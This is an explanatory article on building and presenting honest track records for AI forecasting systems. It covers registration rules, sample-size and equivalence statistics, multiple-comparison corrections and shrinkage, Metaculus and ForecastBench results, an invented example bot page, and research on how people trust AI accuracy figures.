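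### Registration, fixed questions and a list of the dead

Developers must also register a system before its first forecast. They give an outside body the system's name, version and owner, the set of questions it will answer, and the date it will start. Forecasts made before that date do not count toward its track record.

Registration doesn't stop private testing, but it removes most of the benefit of a lucky test. Suppose a company privately tries 100 coin-flipping bots and registers the one that got 33 out of 50. The bot's public record starts at zero, and it will probably get about 25 of the next 50. Hash commitments can prove when a developer made a forecast, but a register also shows how many systems the developer entered. Entrants can stay anonymous on the leaderboard at first by giving their names to the organiser, who publishes them on a date fixed in advance, whatever the results.

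Singh and colleagues go further, recommending that Chatbot Arena permanently publish the score of every version a company submits, including private ones, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. These rules make sense for a site that runs the private tests itself, but they would be hard to enforce in forecasting, where anyone can privately run a hundred bots on public questions and wait for the outcomes. A forecasting site can only insist on publishing the scores of registered systems.

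Scoring a system on a fixed set of questions keeps its developer from preserving an early lead by withdrawing. Suppose a bot registers for 200 questions, beats the market's Brier score by an average of 0.05 on the first 20, and withdraws. If the record keeper enters the market price as the bot's forecast on the other 180, its average lead falls from 0.05 to 0.005.

This default also makes failures look smaller. If a bot trails the market by 0.05 on its first 20 questions, its developer can withdraw it and it will finish only 0.005 behind, when it might have finished 0.05 behind had it continued. The record therefore needs to show the date the bot stopped next to its score over the full set, so that readers can see when a developer repeatedly withdraws bots after 20 bad questions.

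The last rule is to list retired systems permanently, on the same page as those still running. Each entry needs the system's start and end dates, number of resolved forecasts, score, baseline's score and reason for retirement. CFA Institute requires firms to keep a closed composite on their list for only five years, but an AI record has little reason for a time limit because a line in a table takes almost no effort to keep. The page should also show each developer's average score across all its registered systems next to the score of the one it advertises.

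The claims of AI advisers may be spread across websites and social media, so the keeper also has to save copies of them. Forethought expects people to delete old posts that now look wrong. With a copy, the keeper can still count a deleted prediction in the score and note that its author removed it.

The developer shouldn't hold the only copy of its forecasting records. When a company closes, its website usually disappears, along with the evidence of its forecasts, and companies with poor forecasts are probably more likely to close.

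## How many forecasts it takes to tell skill from luck

A record that includes every failure can still be too short to separate skill from luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a prediction tournament that the University of York's mathematics department ran on the 2010 football World Cup. MacKay won, with an average Brier score over 64 matches that was 0.002 better than that of the runner-up, who had simply worked out probabilities from bookmakers' odds. MacKay concludes that the winner "had probably got lucky".

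### The sample size formula

The number of questions needed to compare two forecasters on the same list is

n = (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

where d is the true difference between their average scores and s is the standard deviation of the score differences, meaning how much the gap between them typically varies from one question to the next. The formula gives 80% statistical power at the 5% level. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference in skill of a given size, and the 5% is the chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

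The 2.8 comes from four steps.

1. Luck moves the average gap over n questions by a typical amount of s ÷ √n, called the standard error.
2. A test at the 5% level calls a gap significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good forecasters will end up that far apart 5% of the time.
3. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall short of the threshold half the time. To clear it 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8.
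4. Setting d equal to 2.8 × s ÷ √n and solving for n gives the formula.

These steps assume that chance variation in the average gap follows a bell curve. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) proves that it does, under mild conditions, when there are enough questions. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many.

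MacKay's main example compares an expert who knows the true probabilities with a rival who is always 10 points off. Suppose every event has a true chance of 50%. The expert says 50% each time and always scores 0.25. The rival says 40% or 60% at random and scores 0.16 or 0.36, for an average of 0.26. The true difference between their average scores is 0.01, and the standard deviation of the difference on each question is 0.1, so the formula gives 28², or 784 questions.

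| Questions | Chance that the rival finishes ahead | Chance that the expert's lead is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 17% |
| 400 | 2% | 52% |
| 784 | 0.3% | 80% |

With 400 questions, the expert will almost certainly be ahead, but the lead will pass the test only about half the time. If MacKay's World Cup forecasts typically differed from the runner-up's by 10 percentage points, confirming a true lead of 0.002 would take about 19,600 matches, or about 300 World Cups of that size.

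*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, in Metaculus Journal, simulates a perfect forecaster competing against a noisy one. In one such comparison, the difference between them was statistically significant less than half the time, even with 100 questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) reports that the noisy forecaster won 24% of the simulated 50-question tournaments at one noise level. Lu uses this result to criticise a 2024 study that found language models rivalled human forecasters, because it used only 30 questions. If per-question differences in Brier score have a standard deviation of 0.1, a 30-question test has at least an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference only when that difference is about 0.05 or more, which is a third of a typical Brier score of 0.15.

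### Why the forecasters should answer the same questions

Lu's test used 334 questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 with a standard error of 0.010, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.154 with a standard error of 0.014. If the two models had answered different questions, the gap of 0.019 would be only about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be due to luck.

Because o3 and GPT-4.1 answered the same questions, the luck that comes from events that surprise everyone, which is much of the luck in a Brier score, cancels when the record keeper subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question. MacKay shows that the standard deviation of the difference is then roughly no larger than the typical difference between the two sets of forecasts. If the models' forecasts typically differed by 10 points, the gap between their scores is about 3.5 standard errors and almost certainly real, but if they typically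 differed by 20 points, it is only 1.7. A table that gives each model's score and margin of error separately doesn't show how much the forecasts differed, so a record also needs to include the forecasts or the standard deviation of the score differences.

Testing two forecasters on the same questions can save a great deal of time. For forecasters whose scores vary as much as o3's, detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 5,000 questions each if they answered different questions. If they answer the same questions and typically differ by 10 points, 784 are enough.

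### Metaculus's professionals against bots

Metaculus has run the longest series of paired comparisons between people and AI systems, comparing a team of its professional forecasters with a team of top bots in six seasons. Both sides answer the same questions, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It now picks the bot team by performance on other questions in the same tournament, so luck on the shared questions can't help a bot get selected.

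For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bot team's head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability). An average of −11.3 means that the bots typically assigned the actual outcome about 89% as much probability as the professionals did.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
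| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

In the first season, ten professionals competed against nine bots on 113 questions, and Metaculus found the professionals significantly better (p = 0.036). A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the two sides were equally accurate. In the second season, the bot team was a single bot, and the professionals' lead was no longer significant (p = 0.079). Metaculus headlined that report "bots are closing the gap", although it noted that the improvement wasn't significant either. The gap doubled in the third season.

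By mid-2025 the professionals were clearly better than the bots (p = 0.00001 over 93 questions), but Metaculus still couldn't tell whether the bots were improving, because a true score of −15 in all four seasons would have fitted every season's confidence interval. The contest had also changed. The 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and the multiple-choice questions added in 2025 were hard for the bots.

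The jump to −1.25 in spring 2026, by contrast, is an improvement of nearly 19 points, about four standard errors, so the bots really did catch up a lot. It is much harder to establish whether they caught up completely. The spring interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so confirming a true gap of 1.25 would take (2.8 × 18 ÷ 1.25)², or about 1,650 questions. That is 17 times the 99 that Metaculus used, whereas the 20-point gap of mid-2025 needed only 34. At three seasons a year, collecting 1,650 questions would take more than five years, and the bots would change many times in that period.

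In summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points, and Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935. This is weaker evidence of a tie than the spring result, because the gap and p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. The interval in the table's last row follows from that standard error. The summer scores are consistent with a true lead of six points for either the professionals or the bots. Confirming a true gap of 0.26 would take more than 1,000 times as many questions. The change from spring to summer wasn't significant either (p = 0.784).

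The professionals also beat the bots on 64% of the spring questions, about 63 of 99. Coin flips would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. But many of the bots' wins were larger than the professionals' wins, and the average scores were almost level, so the split doesn't prove that the professionals were more skilled.

### Why "not significantly different" does not mean equal

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters on ForecastBench. It tested the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values, which count only gaps in one direction, were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All were above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the institute couldn't reject the hypothesis for any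 of these systems.

With few questions, a test can easily miss a real difference between forecasters. MacKay's rival, who is 10 points off every time, has an 83% chance of being "statistically indistinguishable" from a perfect forecaster after 100 questions. A p-value of 0.41 means that equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large, in that direction, 41% of the time, not that there is a 41% chance the two are equal. The result with a p-value of 0.14 is also called "statistically indistinguishable", although it fits equality noticeably less well.

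The institute claims in its title only that AI models have "likely" reached parity, and it cautions that the results could shift as more questions resolve and that they fit parity better than AI superiority. In November, Alexander cited the report less cautiously, linking to it in support of the statement that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. Good Judgment, by contrast, cited Metaculus's professionals as leading the AI systems "by a large margin", which fits the results for seasons up to mid-2025 but not for spring 2026.

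The institute also points out that many of the systems' 95% intervals overlap substantially. This is weak evidence that the systems are equally good, because a paired test can find a clear difference between two systems whose intervals overlap, as it might for o3 and GPT-4.1. ForecastBench can't run a paired test between its best systems and the superforecasters, who last answered questions in 2024.

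### What a test of equivalence requires

No finite test can show that two forecasters are exactly equally good. The tester instead chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter to a user, and assumes the forecasters differ by more than that, in one direction or the other, until the data rule it out. In practice, the whole 90% interval for the difference must lie inside the margin.

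For an event that happens, a 5-point margin is the difference in score between a forecast of 70% and one of about 67%. If Metaculus had set that margin before its 2026 seasons, the bots would have passed in spring, when the 90% interval ran from −4.3 to 1.8. They would have narrowly failed in summer, when it ran from −5.6 to 5.0, even though the gap was smaller. With a margin of 2 points, they would have failed in both seasons. Choosing the margin afterwards would let the tester pick the result. Metaculus did not declare a tie, and warned that its spring result "should not be confused with a tie".

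If two forecasters really are equal, they need (2.93 × s ÷ margin)² questions for an 80% chance of passing, where s is the standard deviation. In spring, s was 18, so a margin of 5 points takes about 110 questions and a margin of 2 points takes about 700, or seven seasons.

Testing the claim that Cassi's system matches superforecasters would take much more data than is available. On market questions, Dominus calculated that Cassi's system beat the market's Brier score by 0.0220 (interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and that superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 (interval 0.0016 to 0.0354). Cassi's system is therefore 0.0047 ahead, but the 90% interval for that difference runs from about 0.016 behind to 0.025 ahead. Showing that the two are within 0.01 of each other would take roughly 13 times as much data for each. The superforecasters have 57 resolved market questions and would need about 750.

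Cassi's system may well be as good as the superforecasters, and on these numbers it is the better choice. But a buyer who cares about a difference of 0.015 can't yet rule one out.

### Questions that move together

All of these calculations count each question as a separate piece of evidence. Lu's set included groups of questions asking whether inflation would be below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%. One published figure determines all three answers, so together the questions provide little more evidence than one would.

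The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. For groups of m questions, it is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between the score differences within a group. Take 100 questions in ten groups of ten, each group about one region's economy, with a correlation of 0.3. The effective sample size is 100 ÷ 3.7, or 27. A keeper who ignores this will print an interval about half as wide as it should be.

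Metaculus deals with the problem by giving related questions in the bot tournament a weight below one. In spring 2026, removing the weights left the same ten bots at the top and only swapped 8th and 10th place. The questions professionals answer all have a weight of one, so the intervals in the table are somewhat too narrow if some of those questions were related.

Tests can be correlated, just as questions can. Metaculus ran each of eight models as two bots, one with standard reasoning and one with more, and the bot with more reasoning won all eight comparisons. If each comparison were an independent coin flip, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. But Metaculus warns that all eight pairs answered the same questions, so if extra reasoning happened to help on a few of them, it could have helped every pair at once.

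Dominus's intervals treat the superforecasters' 57 market questions as independent, although all the forecasts date from a single day in July 2024. One political surprise that autumn could have raised or lowered many of their scores at once. It is safer to group all questions that the same event could affect, average the score differences within each group, and apply the sample size formula to the groups.

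### Checking as results arrive

The 5% false alarm rate applies to a keeper who tests once. A keeper who tests after every 20 questions, and announces a winner the first time the gap is significant, risks a false alarm at each test. If two forecasters are equally good, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with five evenly spaced checks and 25% with twenty, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue indefinitely.

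ForecastBench updates its leaderboard every night. Cassi's system first passed the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June 2026, and the institute announced it in July. A system only as good as the superforecasters would have a good chance of passing them on some night, and the chance that at least one system does so is higher still when many are on the board. Cassi was still about a point ahead in mid-August, so its lead was more than a single night's luck, though its June and August scores were based mostly on the same questions.

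The simplest way to avoid false alarms from repeated checks is to announce a single test date in advance, as a tournament with a fixed season does. Someone who keeps a track record and plans to check it five times can use a stricter threshold of about 1.6% for each check, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* offers a method for people who want to check the results every day. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and, before each question, stakes part of the money on forecaster A scoring better than forecaster B. The payoff depends on the difference between their scores. If A is no better than B on average, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of the balance ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The record's keeper can therefore check the balance every day and declare A better if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a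 false alarm.

The method needs no assumptions about how forecasts or outcomes behave. Its main results cover any score with fixed limits, such as the Brier score, but the log score has no lower limit and needs a different version. Because the method allows people to check the results at any time, it usually takes more questions to reach a conclusion than a single test on a fixed date.

### Rare events

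A long list of questions can provide very little evidence of skill. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so their outcomes already seemed nearly certain.

Suppose each question asks about an event with a true chance of 1%. One forecaster always says 1% and another always says 2%, twice the true chance. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by only 0.0001, and by the formula, it takes about 3,100 questions to detect that difference. About 31 of those events will happen. With only 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happen, and a forecaster who said 0% every time would then have a perfect score.

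For rare events, a record has to include the number that occurred as well as the number of questions. If an AI forecaster gave each of 100 possible disasters a 1% chance and none happened, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. The record's keeper can collect evidence faster by pooling similar events, such as earthquakes in fifty regions instead of one.

A different scoring rule can at least reward honesty about such events. MacKay describes one that pays an earthquake forecaster 1 − q for each forecast of probability q and adds ln q, a negative amount, if the earthquake happens. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the normal payment by about a tenth and reduces the penalty for an earthquake from 13.8 to 2.3. The rule is proper, but a single forecaster's score still depends on whether there was an earthquake.

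### Testing hundreds of forecasters at once

Leaderboards add another source of luck, even when nobody hides a failure. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of about 100 questions with many entrants of varying accuracy. The more accurate of two forecasters will probably win a contest between them, but the winner of a large field is less likely than intuition suggests to be one of the few best. In some simulated fields, the winner was probably not among the most accurate forecasters.

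The best forecaster is less likely to come first as the number of rivals grows, because each rival has a separate chance of a lucky run. MacKay's expert wins about 84% of 100-question contests against one rival who is always 10 points off. The expert comes first only about one time in five against ten such rivals who err independently, and less than one time in a thousand against fifty. The effect is smaller in practice because real questions aren't all coin flips and real rivals make similar mistakes.

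Dominus faced this problem when testing 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price. If none of them differed from the market, about 13 would still appear significantly better by luck. The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this as follows.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
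2. Compare the smallest with 5% × 1/527, the next with 5% × 2/527, and so on down the list.
3. Find the last p-value that is below its threshold, and accept that entry and all those above it.

After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better. The ordinary test had found 437 worse, and the number rose because the correction becomes more lenient when there are many clear results. Among the entries that beat the market, Cassi's system had the smallest p-value, 0.004, but it needed to be below about 0.0001 to be significant.

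The rest of the results also look like luck. Of the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market, about two would appear better by chance alone, and two did: Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human baseline in 2024, and their p-value of 0.017 is decent evidence. It is less reasonable for Cassi, because the institute singled out Cassi's system for topping the same leaderboard that Dominus then tested. A fair uncorrected test of Cassi would use only questions that resolved after the July announcement.

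The procedure also meant that a single entry could not have passed on its own. Dominus estimated p-values by resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times, so the smallest possible value was 0.0005, and at least six entries would have needed that value for any to pass. The finding that no entry beat the market price after correction is therefore compatible with one or two entries having real but modest skill.

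The same correction matters when developers try to find out what makes a bot forecast well. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* tested 33 features of bots against their tournament results. Four had p-values below 0.05, when luck alone would produce one or two, and none remained significant after the correction. The strongest was the use of GPT-5.4 for the final forecast. Metaculus expects the choice of model to keep mattering in later seasons because it also mattered in earlier ones, which is better evidence than the p-value.

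### Shrinking a short record towards the average

Users often have to judge a forecaster long before any test can reach significance. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, an entry called futuresearch answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Its average peer score was at least 16 points, which would have put it in the top five, but Metaculus ranked it 41st because it ranks by total score.

Neither rank is a good estimate of its skill. An average over 51 questions probably owes something to luck, and a total treats every unanswered question as an average performance. A better estimate starts from the average of the whole field and moves towards the bot's own record as the evidence grows:

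estimate = group average + w × (bot's average − group average)

w = V ÷ (V + s² ÷ n)

Here V is the variance of true skill within the group, s is the standard deviation of one bot's scores across questions, and n is the number of questions. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

Most of the numbers here come from the tournament, where peer scores average zero by design. The winning bot's interval implies that s is about 32 points, so for 51 questions s² ÷ n is about 20. The keeper can estimate V from past seasons by subtracting the variance due to luck from the variance of all the bots' averages. If true skill has a standard deviation of 10 points, V is 100 and w is 100 ÷ 120, or 0.83. The table shows this calculation for an average score of 16 over records of different lengths.

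| Questions answered | Weight on the bot's own record | Estimated skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 7.9 |
| 51 | 83% | 13.3 |
| 288 | 97% | 15.5 |

An estimate of 13.3 puts futuresearch roughly level with the bot that finished seventh, far above 41st. Ranking by total score in effect gives its record a weight of 51 ÷ 297, or 17%. That makes sense for a prize, since it encourages entrants to answer every question, but it discounts the record too heavily for someone deciding whose forecasts to use.

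The result depends on V. If true skill varied by only 5 points, the weight on the 51 questions would drop to 55% and the estimate to 8.9. The result also depends on the group the bot is assigned to. The estimate for a new model from a company whose last five bots all trailed the market should start from those bots' average, and the estimate for one from an unknown developer should start from the average of all newcomers. The keeper has to define these groups before the new bot's first question resolves.

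## Showing the record to readers

Most users of an AI forecaster will see its record on a single web page. Even a correct score can mislead them if the page omits the date, a baseline or the number of forecasts scored.

### A page for one bot

Plover is an invented AI forecaster with 240 resolved forecasts. Its page gives the details below a plain two-sentence summary: "Plover has been about as accurate as the market price, which is free. Its small lead could be luck."

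The page shows the number of resolved forecasts beside the 95 still pending, and notes that 80 of those run for more than six months. Otherwise, a user could take a record of mostly short-range forecasts as evidence about long-range ones. The score includes a question only once its deadline has passed, because questions that resolve early mostly resolve "yes" and would inflate the score of a bot that tends to predict upheaval.

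Plover's Brier score is 0.165, against 0.172 for the market price on the same questions at the same times. The lead is 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.021. Including the market's score helps readers judge whether 0.165 is good, and including the interval shows them that Plover may not be better than the market. The gap between the two scores typically varies by 0.11 from question to question, so confirming a lead this small would take about 1,900 questions.

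The calibration chart has a count for every group of forecasts. These are the numbers behind it.

| Plover's forecast | Times given | Times the event happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 4 | 7% |
| 20% | 50 | 11 | 22% |
| 40% | 30 | 13 | 43% |
| 60% | 30 | 17 | 57% |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 95% | 30 | 26 | 87% |

The 80% group contains only 40 forecasts, and a perfectly calibrated bot would do that badly or worse about 9% of the time. Without counts on the chart, the group would look like proof of overconfidence. Events in the 95% group also happened less often than forecast. In the two groups together, 16 events failed to happen when Plover's forecasts implied 9 or 10, and luck alone would produce that about 2% of the time. Choosing the two worst groups after seeing the chart makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but a careful user would still lower Plover's high forecasts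 slightly.

The next table splits the lead over the market by topic, time span and version.

| Group | Resolved | Lead over the market | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic figures | 120 | 0.020 | 0.000 to 0.040 |
| Elections and governments | 80 | 0.000 | −0.024 to 0.024 |
| Wars and ceasefires | 40 | −0.018 | −0.052 to 0.016 |
| Up to a month ahead | 180 | 0.013 | −0.003 to 0.029 |
| More than a month ahead | 60 | −0.011 | −0.039 to 0.017 |
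| Plover 1 (retired) | 150 | 0.012 | −0.006 to 0.030 |
| Plover 2 (current) | 90 | −0.001 | −0.024 to 0.021 |

Someone with a question about a ceasefire could easily assume that Plover's overall lead applies to it, although Plover trails the market on that subject. The version rows help prevent a similar mistake about the current version, because they show that the whole lead comes from one that nobody can use any more. The intervals help readers avoid reading too much into the table. The two versions differ by less than one standard error, so the upgrade may have done no harm, and it wouldn't be surprising if one of the seven rows looked good by luck.

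Plover gave 5% or 95% to 90 questions and was wrong on eight of them. Each miss scored 0.90, and together they make up 18% of its total squared error. The page lists each miss with the market price at the time. If Plover gave 5% to a resignation that happened and the market gave it 6%, the market missed it too. If Plover gave 95% to a ceasefire that the market put at 70%, and it collapsed, the miss counts against Plover. The list keeps users from reading 95% as certainty. Next to it, the page gives the number of such misses a calibrated bot would have had, four or five, so that users don't treat every miss as a failure.

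Finally, the page links to a file of every forecast, with its question, date, version, market price and outcome. For pending forecasts that customers have paid for, the file can hold hashes until the questions resolve. Sceptics can use the file to recompute every figure above and to find problems that a summary could hide, such as ten questions that all depended on one election.

### Correct numbers that mislead

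The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 on 9 April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no forecasts since July 2024. Dominus found that their difficulty-adjusted score had stayed at −0.0173 throughout. The published index fell because it also depends on the average difficulty of all the questions, which had risen by 37%, from about 0.056 to 0.077.

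Comparing scores from different months is misleading. In April the superforecasters led the best AI entry by 80.3 to 75.8, but in August they trailed it by 75.6 to 76.6. A reader who compared the superforecasters' April score with the AI's August score would think people were still nearly four points ahead.

The drift also makes progress harder to see. From April to August the best AI score rose by only 0.8 points, but the Brier scores implied by the index show that the best entry went from about 0.002 behind the market to 0.022 ahead of it, which is more than the superforecasters' lead over the market.

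The file behind the leaderboard has a more serious problem. Until 4 March 2026 it held Brier scores, for which lower is better, and since then it has held the index, for which higher is better, but the column names did not change. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports the institute's older Brier scores, 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, which convert to 71.5 and 68.2 on the index. A program that charts the file across the changeover will show every score jumping by a factor of hundreds overnight, and one that still sorts from lowest to highest will put the worst forecaster on top.

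Even on a single day, the choice of units changes how large a gap looks. Good Judgment wrote in early 2026 that superforecasters were "almost 50% more accurate" than the nearest AI on market questions, citing scores of 0.40 and 0.59. The decimal points must be misplaced, and the scores 0.040 and 0.059, since a Brier score of 0.40 is much worse than always answering 50%. On the index, the same gap is about four points. A reader who sees "50%" will probably imagine a much bigger difference than one who sees "80 against 76".

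The simplest protection is to show first a figure that changes only when the forecaster's results change, such as its margin over the market in Brier points. If the record also uses a friendlier scale, its keeper should date every figure, recompute old scores whenever the scale changes, and rename any column whose contents change.

### Two live pages

CXO Advisory's page of guru grades already does much of this. It shows the number of counted calls beside each guru's score and ranks a rule that always predicts a rise alongside the gurus. Its best feature is a chart that plots how often each guru was bullish against how often they were right. A dashed line marks the score that a guru's bullish or bearish stance alone would have earned, so readers can see who did better than that.

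The letter grades are less helpful. A grade of B sounds like a recommendation, but the always-bullish rule also has a B, and all four gurus with that grade were right less often than the rule. A column headed "beat the rule?" would be clearer.

The page also has no confidence intervals. Jim Paulsen has a B for 14 right out of 23, and Keith Lerner has a D for 11 out of 25. Paulsen's interval runs from about 41% to 78%, which covers grades from D to A, and the difference between the two men's scores could easily be due to luck. CXO Advisory warns further down the page that small samples limit confidence in individual scores, but readers may see the grades and stop before they reach the warning.

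Another chart compares the current outlook of gurus graded A or B with that of gurus graded D or F. On a scale where 100 is totally bullish, the better-graded group stands at 63 and the other at 44. This gap is weaker evidence for buying stocks than it looks. The better-graded line averages only four people, and in a rising market the grades favoured people who were usually bullish, so their optimism now is partly a result of how the page selected them.

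In June 2026, the leaderboard on Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* gave each model a score to two decimal places, with no question count or interval beside it. Four entries, all versions of OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, had scores between 13.59 and 13.74. Even if the scores of two such models differed from question to question only half as much as those of the professionals and bots did in the spring tournament, confirming a gap of 0.15 would take about 28,000 questions. Metaculus has only ever published about 22,000. Ranking these four models in order gives a false impression of precision, and a shared rank would be more accurate.

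Metaculus sets this scale's zero at the skill of GPT-4o, a choice it calls arbitrary, so a new reader could think that a score of 0 means guesswork and that a score of 19 is a percentage. The human baselines are running averages that may move as new questions come in, the same kind of drift that affected the ForecastBench index.

The page's chart of professionals against bots covered only the first four tournaments and appeared under the statement that the professionals "won every season so far". They had been ahead each time, but the chart ended in mid-2025, before the bots nearly closed the gap. A reader would have thought that the professionals were far ahead and pulling away. Metaculus also admits that the axis label, "Pro Lead Over Bots", simplifies a technical score.

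A panel of the bots' biggest wins and losses is a good idea because it shows individual forecasts with their outcomes. The panel opened with three wins for the bots, and a reader who remembers those could forget that the bots lost that season overall. In one of the wins, the professionals gave a 0.7% chance that a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of a 2025 contest, the bots gave 81%, and it happened. Metaculus explains that the bots hadn't found their current ranking and were simply optimistic about AI, so they were right for a poor reason.

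### What people do with an accuracy figure

Even a well-designed page helps only if people use its figures sensibly. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether a speed dater would want to see their date again. After each answer, people saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some had read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, and others had read nothing about its accuracy, but everyone saw the same predictions.

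People who had read a higher stated accuracy switched to the model's answer more often. After 20 predictions, everyone learned that the model had been right 80% of the time so far, and the share of variation in switching explained by the stated accuracy fell from 6.1% to 1.4%. In another experiment by the same researchers, with 1,042 people, the accuracy that people had observed affected their reliance on the model whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

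*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) added the model's confidence in each prediction to the same task. After people had seen results, they switched to the model's prediction more often when its observed accuracy was 95% instead of 55% (by 0.75 standard deviations) and when its stated accuracy was 90% instead of 60% (by 0.19). When the model was more confident, people thought its prediction was more likely to be right, but they followed it no more often.

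So observed accuracy influences people more than stated accuracy, which is only partly sensible. Users have good reason to doubt a figure from someone else's test data, which may not resemble their own questions. But 20 results are a small sample, and a model that is right 80% of the time will often score anywhere from 65% to 95% over 20 questions. A user who has tried Plover 20 times will probably still trust those results over the 240 on its page.

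*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the classic evidence that people lose trust in algorithms that make mistakes. Its participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, though Yin and colleagues' summary, that people lose trust in an algorithm "after witnessing it make a mistake", suggests that one error is enough. In the first study, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

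People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Its forecasts missed by about 23 percentile points on average, and theirs missed by about 27. Choosing the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for using their own forecasts. A 23-point miss looks bad to someone who doesn't know how hard it is to predict students' performance.

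Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw each result separately, with no running total. Yin and colleagues' participants saw a summary instead, and they tended to trust the model more when it had been more accurate than they were, unless its accuracy was far below its stated accuracy. This suggests putting a page's summary and baseline above its list of worst misses. The evidence is indirect, because the tasks differed and Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose one forecaster to use for all the questions.

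In recent work with generative AI, people reacted less strongly to errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would earn $0.50 for each success. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, respectively. Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

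If the tool did as well on the new diagrams as in the demonstration, using it would be worth $0.45 to the first group and $0.25 to the last. The value fell by 20 cents between those groups, but bids fell by only 6 cents. People responded to the record, but much too weakly, and those who saw the best record undervalued the tool most.

With chatbots that argue their case, the danger is that people trust them too much. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right adviser 38% of the time and the always-wrong one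 48%.

Even with feedback, 61% of the students in the first experiment whose adviser had been wrong on all four earlier questions still let it change their minds on a fifth question they felt unsure about. Trust started high and fell only when students saw errors. A public record matters most for this kind of adviser because people usually ask about things they can't check and often never find out whether the answer was right.

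### Displays that improved people's judgement

A display can change how much people rely on an AI without helping them tell its good advice from its bad. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. When a user's first answer differs from the AI's, over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the user switches to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the user rejects. A display matches reliance to accuracy better if it reduces one error more than it increases the other.

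Many displays don't help people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. The way its advice was presented changed how often they followed it, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. A display that only gets people to follow more advice can still look like a success, because it makes them right more often when the AI is usually right. On yes-or-no questions, people who follow 60% of this AI's advice, whether right or wrong, will be right 55% of the time. If a new display gets them to follow 80%, they will be right 65% of the time. With an AI that was usually wrong, the same display would make them right less often.

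*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested how 500 people responded to messages about the risks of using language models for health information. The messages reduced trust but did not make people more confident about when to rely on the models. A general disclaimer at the top of a record page would probably do no better.

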